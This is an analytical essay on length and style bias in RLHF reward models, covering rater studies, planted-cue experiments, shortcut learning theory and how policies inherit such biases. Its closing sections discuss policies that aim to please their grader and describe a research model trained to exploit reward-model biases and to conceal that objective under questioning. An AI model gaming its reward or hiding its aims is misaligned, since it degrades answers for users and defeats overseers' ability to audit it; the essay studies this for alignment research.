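The result has several weaknesses. Individual raters agreed on length no more than chance would predict, with an agreement score of 71.9% when three people choosing at random would score about 75%. Across 89 pairs, though, their overall preference for shorter answers was too strong to be chance. The longer versions also added information. In the sample pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, builds muscle and reduces stress. The long one adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol, in much heavier prose. People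 may have disliked the prose while the reward models responded to the added detail. The 60.1% figure measures only how often the longer answer scored higher, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 3.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) avoid this last problem in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They take a pair of answers that the reward model has already ranked and rewrite one to a different length while trying to keep its meaning. If the ranking reverses in more than half of such rewrites, they classify the original ranking as length-biased. The test therefore detects a length bonus only when it is large enough to decide the comparison. They also cite earlier studies in which human annotators preferred longer answers with the same content, so other raters may not share the preferences of those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

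Other features in the same study show that one reward model can both copy and amplify raters' biases. The reward models seem to have copied the bias toward lists. They scored answers with lists above the same answers in prose 89.5% of the time, and people's preference was about as strong. Raters had chosen the answer with a list in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one answer had one. Jargon looks more like a case of amplifying. Raters had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the training pairs where only one answer had any. In the matched pairs, people chose it 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time.

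People like long answers when the length comes from content. Hu and colleagues divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information, which usually grows with length. They had 25 people who work with language models compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it had written under an instruction to be detailed. People chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time, and GPT-4, acting as a judge, chose them 65.8% of the time. People chose concise answers 10.8% of the time, and GPT-4 chose them 16% of the time.

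Raters who reward information will tend to choose longer answers even if they dislike padding. Hu and colleagues found that the preferred answers were generally longer across 14 widely used preference datasets. They also found that ten common reward models all gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise ones the lowest. These patterns are a bias only if a reward model rewards length instead of information. The preference for longer rewrites in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* might suggest that this happens.

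Hu and colleagues also compared GPT-4 as a judge with people. When they matched the detailed answers with reference answers of similar length, the win rate dropped by about 6 points with people and by 10 with GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4 gave length more weight. When they repeated the comparison with answers from two other models, the drop was again larger with the judge than with people for Llama 3, but smaller for Qwen 1.5.

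### Planting a cue of known strength

With real data, nobody knows how much length influenced the raters' choices. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a known bias to the data themselves. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, did this with formatting, following an earlier method. They took 71,600 comparisons with clear winners and added pairs of answers that were identical except that one used bold type or a list. The label always favoured the formatted answer. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%.

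The resulting reward model scored bold answers above plain ones 89% of the time, and lists above plain text 92.5% of the time. For a reward model trained without the added pairs, the rates were 49% and 52.5%, close to chance. So around 500 bad labels in a dataset of more than 70,000 were enough to make the reward model consistently score bold answers higher.

This is closer to copying than to extreme amplification, because the planted pairs are the only ones in which formatting is the sole difference, and the formatted answer wins in all of them. Even a perfect learner would conclude from these labels that bold type is better when everything else is equal, and the only way to lower the loss on these pairs is to score formatted text higher. The experiment does show that very little biased data is enough to produce the bias. A developer who checked a random sample of a hundred comparisons would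 have about an even chance of seeing no bold pair.

Li and colleagues ran another experiment in which the planted cue was unreliable, which makes it a better test of amplification. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of some answers and varied how often it appeared on the preferred one. Then they tested the reward model on ordinary pairs and on pairs in which they had added the phrase to the worse answer. These are the results when 80% of the training data carried the phrase:

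| How often the phrase was on the preferred answer | Accuracy, ordinary pairs | Accuracy, phrase on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |

In the middle row, the phrase was very common and easy to detect but had no predictive value, and the reward model nearly ignored it. The phrase misled the reward model when it went with the preferred answer and helped when it went with the rejected one. So the direction of the bias followed the labels, and being conspicuous wasn't enough to make the phrase matter. By the formula above, a 70% cue justifies an advantage of 0.85 points. An accuracy loss of about seven percentage points is compatible with that advantage but also with a somewhat larger one, so the experiment neither clearly shows amplification nor rules it out. Where Li and colleagues planted the phrase in less of the data,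 most differences were too small to interpret.

A fixed phrase is much simpler than length because it is either present or absent, and nothing else in the answer depends on it. Length correlates with detail, effort, repetition and much else, so a network has more ways to learn it in place of something raters care about.

### Can the bias arise without a preference in the data?

Li and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the standard training objective is itself prone to producing a preference for longer answers, even without an explicit preference for length in the data. They trained a standard reward model on the Skywork data, where the preferred answers are shorter on average. Counting the prompt, preferred texts average 623 tokens and rejected ones 707. The model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench, a set of test questions for reward models. If Li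 and colleagues are right, the whole bias in this case comes from training rather than from copying preferences in the data.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* offers some support. Its four reward models were trained on the same collection and also tended to score longer answers higher. In 2,500 of the training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found about the same relation between length and labels as in their matched pairs, where people tended to prefer the shorter version.

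But averages can hide a preference for length. Suppose the longer answer wins seven comparisons out of ten by 20 tokens each, and loses the other three by 330 tokens each. The preferred answers are then 85 tokens shorter on average, about the same as in the Skywork data, yet always picking the longer answer would be right 70% of the time. The correlation that Bharadwaj and colleagues computed can hide a preference in the same way. Settling the matter would require the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins, which Singhal and colleagues reported for their datasets.

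The 0.533 is also a raw correlation, so some of it may not be bias. Longer answers on RM-Bench may be better, or may belong to questions on which all answers score well. Li and colleagues compared several methods for removing length bias, including their own, and the lowest correlation any method reached was 0.468, so either the methods remove little of the bias or much of the correlation was never bias.

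Length bias could also come from the language model used to initialise the reward model, rather than from the labels or the objective. Li and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions and suit users' preferences, so their reward model might have inherited a preference for long answers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, suggest that reward models may inherit and amplify irrelevant signals from the language model they start from, but don't test this explanation. The claim that the objective creates length bias without help from the data therefore remains unproven, and the disappearance of the correlation on the balanced Stack data is evidence against it. The weaker claim, that a reward model can favour longer answers even when the preferred answers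 in its data are shorter on average, seems to hold.

### Newer reward models often penalize length

The figures from 2023 describe small models trained on rough data, and the bias has since reversed in some of the best reward models. The clearest example is a mathematics test by Fein and colleagues. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, picked a correct and an incorrect solution, and had the same model expand the correct one. An older reward model favoured the verbose correct answers, while several newer ones penalized them.

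The older, DeBERTa-based reward model distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance when both had ordinary lengths. Its preference for the verbose correct answers was therefore a response to their length, not to the mathematics. Fein and colleagues point out that the developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and apparently overcorrected.

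A reversal like this counts against the idea that training has a fixed bias towards long answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores had a correlation with length of about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is rarely harmful. In both cases the direction of the bias seems to depend on which answers are preferred in the training data.

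A single evaluator's length bias can also change direction as answers get longer. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers in five ranges of length and judge them against its ordinary answers. The win rate rose from 21% at about 150 words to 71% at about 700, then fell to 67% at about 900. The same judge could therefore appear to prefer longer answers in a test comparing 150 words with 350, and shorter ones in a test comparing 700 with 900.

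The newer models also provide the best evidence so far that length can override an ability the network has. On WebGPT, the reward model may have relied on length only because it couldn't judge quality. That doesn't explain well why a network that can pick out the correct solution when it is concise does worse when the same solution is longer. Fein and colleagues removed the component of the network's activations that distinguishes verbose from concise answers. This narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy on the concise answers. Removing a signal for length should have helped much less if the long solutions were simply harder to check or if the rewriting had introduced mistakes.

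This still doesn't show whether the newer models amplified a mild preference for brevity in the curated labels or copied a strong one. Answering that requires knowing how strongly the labels favour short answers over equally correct longer ones, and the mathematics test measures only the finished reward models.

### When the labels themselves are biased

If raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, for whatever reason, a reward model that gives the longer answer a 0.4-point advantage has learned exactly the preference in its labels. The fault lies in the specification rather than the selection of cues, because developers wanted to measure quality but trained the model to predict raters' choices. More data of the same kind would only make the model match those preferences more closely.

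Now suppose the reward model gives the longer answer an advantage of 1.0 points. The longer answer would then win 73% of comparisons with an equally good one, but raters would choose it only 60% of the time. The raters' own bias accounts for 0.4 of the point, and training adds the other 0.6. A policy trained on this reward receives only the total, so it can't distinguish the two parts. But only the 0.6 is relevant to the claim that training gives a cue more weight than its predictivity warrants. The 0.4 is an instance of Christiano's worry about optimizing what people can easily measure, and it would be there even if the reward model learned the raters' preferences perfectly.

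Most published figures for length bias report only the total. A correlation between length and score, a policy that writes longer answers, or a high win rate for padded answers could come from copying the raters' bias, amplifying it in training, or any mixture of the two. Separating them requires the preferences of the people who labeled the training data, measured on pairs of answers with the same content and different lengths. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closest, but the people Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited were not the ones who produced the Skywork labels. If the original raters preferred long answers more strongly than the recruits did, some of what looks like amplification is copying.

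## Why would training learn length before quality?

Training can add to the raters' bias only if it favours some cues for reasons other than how well they predict the labels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls one such reason availability, the ease with which a network can extract and use a cue. Length should be highly available to a language model because the model can measure it without understanding the answer, whereas it has to follow a proof to judge whether the proof is correct.

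The influence of availability depends on how long training runs and on the kind of network. A linear reward model with two cues is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Two cues in a linear reward model

Suppose a reward model can detect only two cues, which of two answers is longer and which is better. The longer answer wins 55.7% of comparisons, as in WebGPT, and the better one wins 80%, an invented figure. Cue $i$ has the value $+a_i$ if it favours the first answer and $-a_i$ if it favours the second. The scale $a_i$ is a crude stand-in for availability, since a cue with a larger scale changes the network's input more.

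The reward model computes the gap between the two scores as $w_L x_L + w_Q x_Q$, where $x_L$ and $x_Q$ are the values of length and quality. Both weights start at zero. Each cue moves the gap by $c_i = w_i a_i$ points.

Let $y$ be $+1$ if raters chose the first answer and $-1$ if they chose the second. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss changes each weight by

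$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\;\sigma\big(-y\,(w_L x_L + w_Q x_Q)\big)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the raters turned down. Pairs that it already gets right with confidence therefore have little effect on the weights. At the start this factor is one half for every pair. The product $y\,x_i$ equals $a_i$ when the cue agrees with the label and $-a_i$ when it doesn't, so its average is $a_i(2p_i - 1)$, where $p_i$ is the cue's predictivity. The first step therefore changes the contribution by

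$$\Delta c_i = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,a_i^2\,(2p_i - 1)$$

A cue's early effect on the score grows with the square of its scale, because a larger scale makes the weight update larger and also makes each unit of weight move the score further. The factor $2p - 1$ is 0.114 for length and 0.6 for quality, which is 5.3 times as large. Length therefore leads at first if its scale is more than $\sqrt{5.3} \approx 2.3$ times that of quality.

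Quality eventually contributes more to the reward than length does. If the two cues make errors independently, the loss is lowest when each cue contributes an advantage of $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, where $p_i$ is its predictivity. That is 0.23 points for length and 1.39 for quality, about six times as much. The cues' scales no longer matter, because training can compensate for a large scale with a small weight.

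In this example, then, length leads quality only briefly, early in training. If length has five times the scale of quality, quality catches up after roughly 6% of the time it needs to reach 90% of its final contribution. A larger scale hardly changes this, because length's contribution levels off near 0.23 regardless. Length also never gets more weight than its predictivity warrants.

### When cues overlap or quality is hard to compute

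The errors of real cues aren't independent. Li and colleagues point out that annotators are instructed to choose the more informative answer, which is usually longer. Suppose length predicts the annotators' choices only for this reason. If quality predicts their choices with 80% accuracy, the better answer would have to be the longer one in 59.5% of pairs for length to reach its 55.7%.

The best weight for length is now zero, because length adds no information about the label once quality is taken into account. But the first update is the same as before, since it depends only on how well each cue agrees with the label on its own. With the same scales, the contribution of length rises to about 0.2 points, then falls as the network learns to use quality. When quality is halfway to its final contribution, length still adds about 0.1 points, which is amplification that further training removes.

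The example also gives the network a ready-made quality cue, whereas a real network has to compute one over several layers. Suppose quality's contribution is the product of two weights in successive layers, which start out equal and have a product of 0.001. The update to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the contribution grows at a rate proportional to its size. It takes more than ten times as long to reach 0.23 as in the linear model.

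A network may also never learn to judge quality well. If its best estimate agrees with raters in only 60% of pairs, quality should contribute 0.41 points, less than twice as much as length. More training wouldn't help, because the network already makes the best use of what it can detect. The WebGPT reward model, which correctly predicted 61.5% of labels, may have been close to this situation.

### Networks that keep the easy cue

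In the linear model, training for longer removes most amplification. Experiments with nonlinear networks give less reason to expect that developers could remove it this way.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. The first half of each string contained an easy cue, which a single weighted sum can detect. The second half contained a hard cue based on an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, so neither input is informative without the other. They kept the hard cue's agreement with the label at 90%, varied the easy cue's agreement from 50% to 100%, and measured reliance on each cue by making the other uninformative.

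The networks were able to compute the hard cue, since they relied on it when the easy cue was a poor predictor. But they relied more on the easy cue even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. This may partly reflect a shortage of data, because they had just 256 training examples and a complicated rule usually takes more examples to learn reliably.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained image networks on pictures in which two of three properties (colour, shape and texture) predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The properties ranked in the same order by how easily a linear readout could recover them from an untrained network. In some cases, the less favoured property was harder to recover after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

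Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference for simple cues. They call a cue simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes. In one dataset, each example had fifty coordinates. One coordinate separated the two classes with a single cut but was only 95% accurate. Each of the other 49 predicted the class perfectly, but the classes alternated along it in seven bands, so a network needed six cuts to use it.

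The trained networks scored about 95% on new examples. When Shah, Tamuly and colleagues randomized the simple coordinate, accuracy fell to chance (50%), so the networks had learned nothing useful from the 49 perfect cues. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple coordinate. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't change the result.

Four standard image networks gave a similar result on images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a lorry. They classified the images perfectly using only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from lorries with 95.4% accuracy when the digit couldn't be used.

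The experimenters built these datasets with cleanly separated cues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Answer quality, by contrast, has several parts, and a reward model may learn spelling and relevance quickly but factual accuracy much later or never.

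### How one cue can starve another

Gradient starvation is the usual explanation for why a network would keep ignoring perfect cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a general theory in *Gradient Starvation*.

The cause is the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in the update above. Once the network gets an example right with confidence because of one cue, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, including the part of the gradient that would have taught the network a second cue. Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the network's response to $j$ at the end of training:

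$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the final response to feature $j$. They prove that this happens in a linearized network when two features differ in strength and training couples them. They also imagine a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book's games, so training does not push it to learn chess.

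Their simplest experiment uses two crescents of points that only a curved line can separate with a wide margin. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just barely separate them, the network learned the straight line. Longer training didn't bring back the curve, and neither did other regularizers, optimizers or architectures.

In another experiment, networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The colour of the digit agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A network with standard training scored 23.7% on the test. One with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps examples from dropping out of the gradient, scored 68.4%. It still used colour but had learned the shapes as well. (Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test data, so these scores are optimistic.)

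This shows how badly a starved network can fail, but not that availability can outweigh predictivity. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, fewer than colour did. Even a perfect learner would have relied on colour when the two disagreed.

The two-cue example lets us estimate how much learning length could reduce the gradient for quality. Once length has reached its best weight, the gradient for quality shrinks to $4p(1-p)$ of its initial value, where $p$ is the fraction of comparisons that length predicts correctly. A cue that is right 95% of the time would remove 81% of the gradient, but length is right only 55.7% of the time and removes just over 1%.

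Length is much too weak a cue on WebGPT to starve quality of gradient across the whole dataset. It could do so on the few easy pairs where Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model made confident predictions that followed length. But most pairs in their data kept a margin near zero, and such pairs still contribute half the maximum gradient per pair, as much as at the start of training. The reward model therefore had plenty of opportunity to learn quality. It probably failed because quality was hard to compute or because the labels were noisy.

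### Availability against predictivity

To measure the effect of availability properly, we need to know how much the best possible classifier would rely on the easy cue. Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as a network's reliance on that cue minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it.

They generated pairs of hidden values, one for each cue, and embedded them in 100-dimensional inputs. The less available cue agreed with the label 90% of the time in every condition. They made the other cue more available by multiplying it by a constant, much like the scale in the two-cue example. When this cue had 64 times the scale and agreed with the label 85% of the time, the networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and deeper networks showed a larger bias.

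Linear networks had little or no such bias. This fits the two-cue example, in which scale no longer matters at the end of training. But a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Real reward models are deep and nonlinear, so further training may fix less than the linear example suggests.

For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule. The network is biased towards the more available of two cues if

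$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2) > 0$$

where $a$ is a cue's scale and $\mu$ increases with its predictivity. At equal predictivity, the more available cue always wins. A predictivity of 55.7% corresponds to a $\mu$ of 0.14, and 80% to 0.84. By this rule, length would need about 5.9 times the scale of quality before the network was biased towards it. Nobody knows the real ratio.

The easy cues in these experiments were much better predictors than length is:

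| Experiment | Predictivity of easy cue | Predictivity of hard cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen, binary digits | 80% | 90% | Networks preferred the easy cue |
| Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, fifty coordinates | 95% | 100% | Networks used only the easy cue |
| Hermann and colleagues, scaled cues | 85% | 90% | Networks relied on the easy cue too much |

In every row, the easy cue is at most ten percentage points behind the hard one. These experiments make it plausible that a network would overweight length on pairs where length is a strong predictor, such as those that differ greatly in length. They don't show whether a cue that is right 55.7% of the time can displace one that is right 80%, and Hermann and Lampinen's networks went back to the hard cue when the easy one was weak.

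Availability and predictivity may also be harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability while varying its correlation with the true label, and availability rose with the correlation. Similarly, a cue's early growth in the two-cue example depends on the product of squared scale and $2p - 1$. Researchers who infer availability from how fast a network learns a cue are therefore partly measuring predictivity.

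### Competing cues in language models

Language models also seem to learn shallow cues first. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether models understand sentence constructions, for example by asking who provided the receipt after "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt". Early in training, a model answered randomly. It then seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as choosing the nearest noun, before its judgements became more accurate. The shortcut was temporary, as in the linear example.

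*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes how a model can get stuck at such a stage. A text may be predictable from a familiar phrase, its style or its topic, and the loss drops as soon as the model learns any one of these. The paper treats a low or steadily falling loss as a sign that an example contains an easy feature, and proposes showing the model the other examples more often. But a low loss doesn't prove that the model used a shallow cue, because an example can also be easy when its meaning is clear. Singhal and colleagues tried something similar by keeping only low-confidence pairs, but this barely reduced the correlation with length on WebGPT.

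In one established test, a model first learns from sentences whose label fits both a grammatical property and a surface property, such as length. It is then tested on sentences where only the grammatical property predicts the label. *ROSE* (2022) used this test and found that models fine-tuned with its method preferred grammar more strongly than models with ordinary fine-tuning did. The preference for a surface cue therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the data. But sentence length is unrelated to the grammatical property, whereas a longer answer often explains more.

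More recently, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) planted shortcuts in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A signal in the written steps always agreed with the correct answer during training, but not in the test. In one version the signal was a value the model could copy, and in another it was whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the text. Models that saw all the steps often followed the signal when it was wrong. Recursive models, which work on one part of the problem at a time and couldn't see the signal, were much more stable. This shows that language models still take shortcuts, but because the signal predicted the answer perfectly in training, it doesn't show that they prefer an easy cue to a better one.

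Unlike most of these networks, reward models start from a pretrained language model, and the order in which a network learns features can matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) measured how much of the variation in a network's activations was explained by an easy feature and how much by a hard one. The easy feature dominated when the network learned both at once. The gap disappeared when the network was pretrained on the hard feature, provided the measurement counted every input pattern relevant to that feature. These results concern what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses, but they suggest that a pretrained model may have a head start on judging quality over small networks trained from scratch.

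### In what sense is length simple?

People often explain results like these by saying that networks prefer simple solutions. For a cue such as length, "simple" could mean that the cue takes few bits to describe, that a linear readout can recover it from a network's activations, or that networks learn it early.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) develops the first meaning by treating learning as compression. A rule's total length is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to record the labels given the rule. A complicated rule has a shorter total length than a simple one only if there is enough data for its better predictions to save more bits than its longer description adds.

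For the cues in our example, a length rule saves 0.0094 bits per comparison and a quality rule saves 0.278. Suppose the length rule takes 20 bits to describe and the quality rule takes 10,000 (both figures are invented). The length rule saves more bits than it takes to describe after about 2,100 comparisons, and the quality rule has the larger net saving after about 37,000. With these numbers, the length rule would be better for a dataset the size of WebGPT, and the quality rule would be better for one the size of Stack. The correlation between length and score was indeed lower on Stack, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

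On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features along the same path as an ideal compressor. So length may have an advantage because of limited data as well as limited training. A pretrained model should need far fewer extra bits to describe quality, so it should switch from length to quality earlier.

But a rule with a short description isn't necessarily easy for a network to learn. Exclusive-or, for example, takes only a few words to define, yet it was the hard cue for the networks in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment. No single input correlates with it, so gradient descent gets little signal at first. Conversely, a rule that checks whether a word appears in a long list of unrelated words takes many bits to write down, but a linear readout can apply it as soon as the network represents each word separately.

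How easily a readout can recover a cue also depends on the network. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measured this in GPT-2, an early language model, as the number of bits a small classifier needed to learn a feature from the model's activations. Across ten combinations of features, the misleading feature took between 0.19 and 5.64 times as many bits as the intended one, so a misleading feature that seems superficial to us isn't necessarily easier to extract from the model.

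The order of learning also depends on the data. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones. It also says networks may instead be biased towards frequent patterns, and that patterns with simple statistics may happen to be common. If so, a network might learn length early because length differs in almost every pair of responses, while any particular kind of factual error is rare. Adding more examples of a subtle error would then help the network learn to detect it sooner, even though the error would be no simpler to describe.

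### Does a bias towards simple cues favour "score well"?

The distinction matters for the claim that training will give AI systems the goal of seeming good. The goal "score well with whoever is grading" can be stated briefly, while a full description of what helps people might be very long. If training favoured goals with short descriptions, we would have a reason to expect policies that pursue scores.

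But unlike a habit of padding, pursuing scores requires some notion of a grader and of what the grader rewards. Either notion may be useless without the other, so pursuing scores seems more like the exclusive-or than like length. A bias towards easily available cues therefore favours the padding habit, at least early in training.

More capable models might learn the goal "score well" more easily. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has seen text about exams, marking schemes and people who flatter their bosses, so it may already have a usable representation of what a grader wants. The same text contains many examples of people being helpful, which should make helpfulness easier to learn too. The experiments on competing cues can't settle which effect is larger, because they measure how networks use features of their inputs rather than which goals they learn. A readout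 can show that a network represents a grader's preferences, but not that it has the goal of satisfying them.

A habit that a policy learns early in training could also prevent it from learning anything better, much as the red arrows prevent a network from learning chess. If padding earned nearly the maximum reward whatever the answer contained, training would do little to change a policy that padded. When the reward also depends on content, the policy can still gain by improving its answers or by finding other ways to increase the reward. Which of the two it learns depends on what the grader can detect and how hard each is to learn.

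## Does a policy trained on a biased reward model take on the bias as a goal?

A biased reward model can greatly change a policy's behaviour without giving the policy a goal. Suppose a padded answer scores 0.5 points more than a plain one of equal quality, and $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of padding by $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model padded 1% of its answers, the best policy would pad 60%. Raters with exactly this bias would choose the padded answer over the plain one only 62% of the time.

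The same formula covers gradual differences in length. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers follow a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and each extra token adds $k$ points to the score. The best policy's lengths then follow the same curve around a higher mean:

$$\mu^* = \mu + \frac{k s^2}{\beta}$$

With $s$ at 300 tokens and $\beta$ at 0.1, a bonus of 0.13 points per 100 tokens adds 1,170 tokens to the average answer. If two equally good answers differed by 100 tokens, raters with that bias would choose the longer one 53% of the time, a preference that a developer could easily miss.

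Growth of about this size happens in practice. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, against a learned reward model using GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a set of difficult chat prompts, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The model's benchmark score also rose, from 77.2 to 90.6, so the longer answers might have been better.

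A second run suggests that the extra length did little for quality. Li, Lou and colleagues multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to others in its group. At the strength they chose, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one of twice that length keeps 60%. The resulting policy averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8. They attribute the growth in length in the first run to the reward model's length bias, which seems plausible but leaves open what the policy learned.

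### Habit, preference or aim

A policy that writes long answers may do so out of habit. It may instead prefer length, in which case it would look for ways to produce more text. Or it may aim for a high score from the reward model and expect long answers to earn one. All three would produce the same long answers in training but different behaviour in other situations.

| Situation | Habit of writing at length | Preference for length | Aim to please the reward model |
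|---|---|---|---|
| The reward starts to favour short answers | Answers shorten gradually as training continues | Answers shorten in training, but the policy may still produce length where the reward doesn't penalize it | Answers shorten as soon as the policy learns of the change |
| Length uses up a budget that the policy needs for its task | The policy pads anyway and may fail the task | The policy gives up some success for length, or finds a cheaper way to write more | The policy pads only if this still raises its score |
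| The policy learns that the grader also likes lists | No change | No change, unless lists help it write more | More lists |

These predictions apply before further training reshapes the policy. With enough updates, a habit, a preference and an aim could all lead to the behaviour that the new reward favours. In the run where Li, Lou and colleagues penalised length, answers first grew and then shrank. The policy was learning from the penalty the whole time, so this run can't distinguish between the three.

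Telling a helpful policy that graders score lists higher creates a different problem, because the policy may infer that users prefer lists too and write more of them to help users. Ruling this out requires a grader that rewards something users don't want.

A policy can also combine the three. It might pad its answers from habit in ordinary conversation but reason about its grader when writing code, because the tests make the grader obvious.

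### Creature words that outgrew their reward

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5 models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and traces the habit to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found the words concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

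Some of this came from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language, but the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality also tended to favour the creatures. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning on the same task, with and without creature words, and those with creature words received higher scores from this reward in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This looks like a style bias in which a creature word serves as an easy cue for playfulness. However, the outputs may have differed in more than the creature words, since those with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways.

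The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. To use invented figures, if mentions tripled from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 other answers. Training would have this effect if it raised the log-odds of creature words by the same amount everywhere. The model uses the same weights in both settings, and a reward that applies in only one of them doesn't discourage creature words in the other.

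Imitation probably spread the words further. OpenAI reuses some model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce text. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the data and the original reward may both have contributed.

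A habit fits this account best. A policy that aimed for high reward, and knew where the reward applied, would have mentioned goblins only in Nerdy conversations. A policy that was wrong about where the reward applied might have mentioned them elsewhere, but a habit explains that equally well. A preference for creatures is harder to rule out. A policy with that preference might steer open-ended conversations towards folklore, or find ways to mention creatures when told not to. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex, but doesn't report how the model behaved when mentioning creatures had drawbacks or was forbidden.

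The case shows a bias in a reward spreading to behaviour that the reward never scored. This partly matches a proxy goal, which might also generalize beyond its original setting, but OpenAI's account doesn't require the model to have pursued creatures as a goal.

### A model trained to exploit reward models

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to pursue such a bias as a goal and study how it behaves. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They were reproducing a model that Anthropic had built for an exercise in which four teams investigated its hidden objective.

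The model was first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. For example, according to these documents, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and health advice lower if it recommends seeing a doctor.

Next, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled several answers to each of a set of chat prompts. For some of the samples, they instructed the model to maximize its reward-model score. A language model then counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and they used DPO to train the policy to favour answers with high counts over answers with low ones. They held out five biases from this stage by removing every example in which their classifiers found one of the five to apply.

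Finally, they trained the model to resist questions about its objective. Before this stage, the model often admitted its objective under automated questioning, but afterwards it almost never did.

The main test is the held-out biases, which the model had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting in training. DPO still made the model exploit them more often. Learning a separate habit for each trained bias would not produce this. The model seems to have learned something more general, such as doing whatever it has read that reward models score highly.

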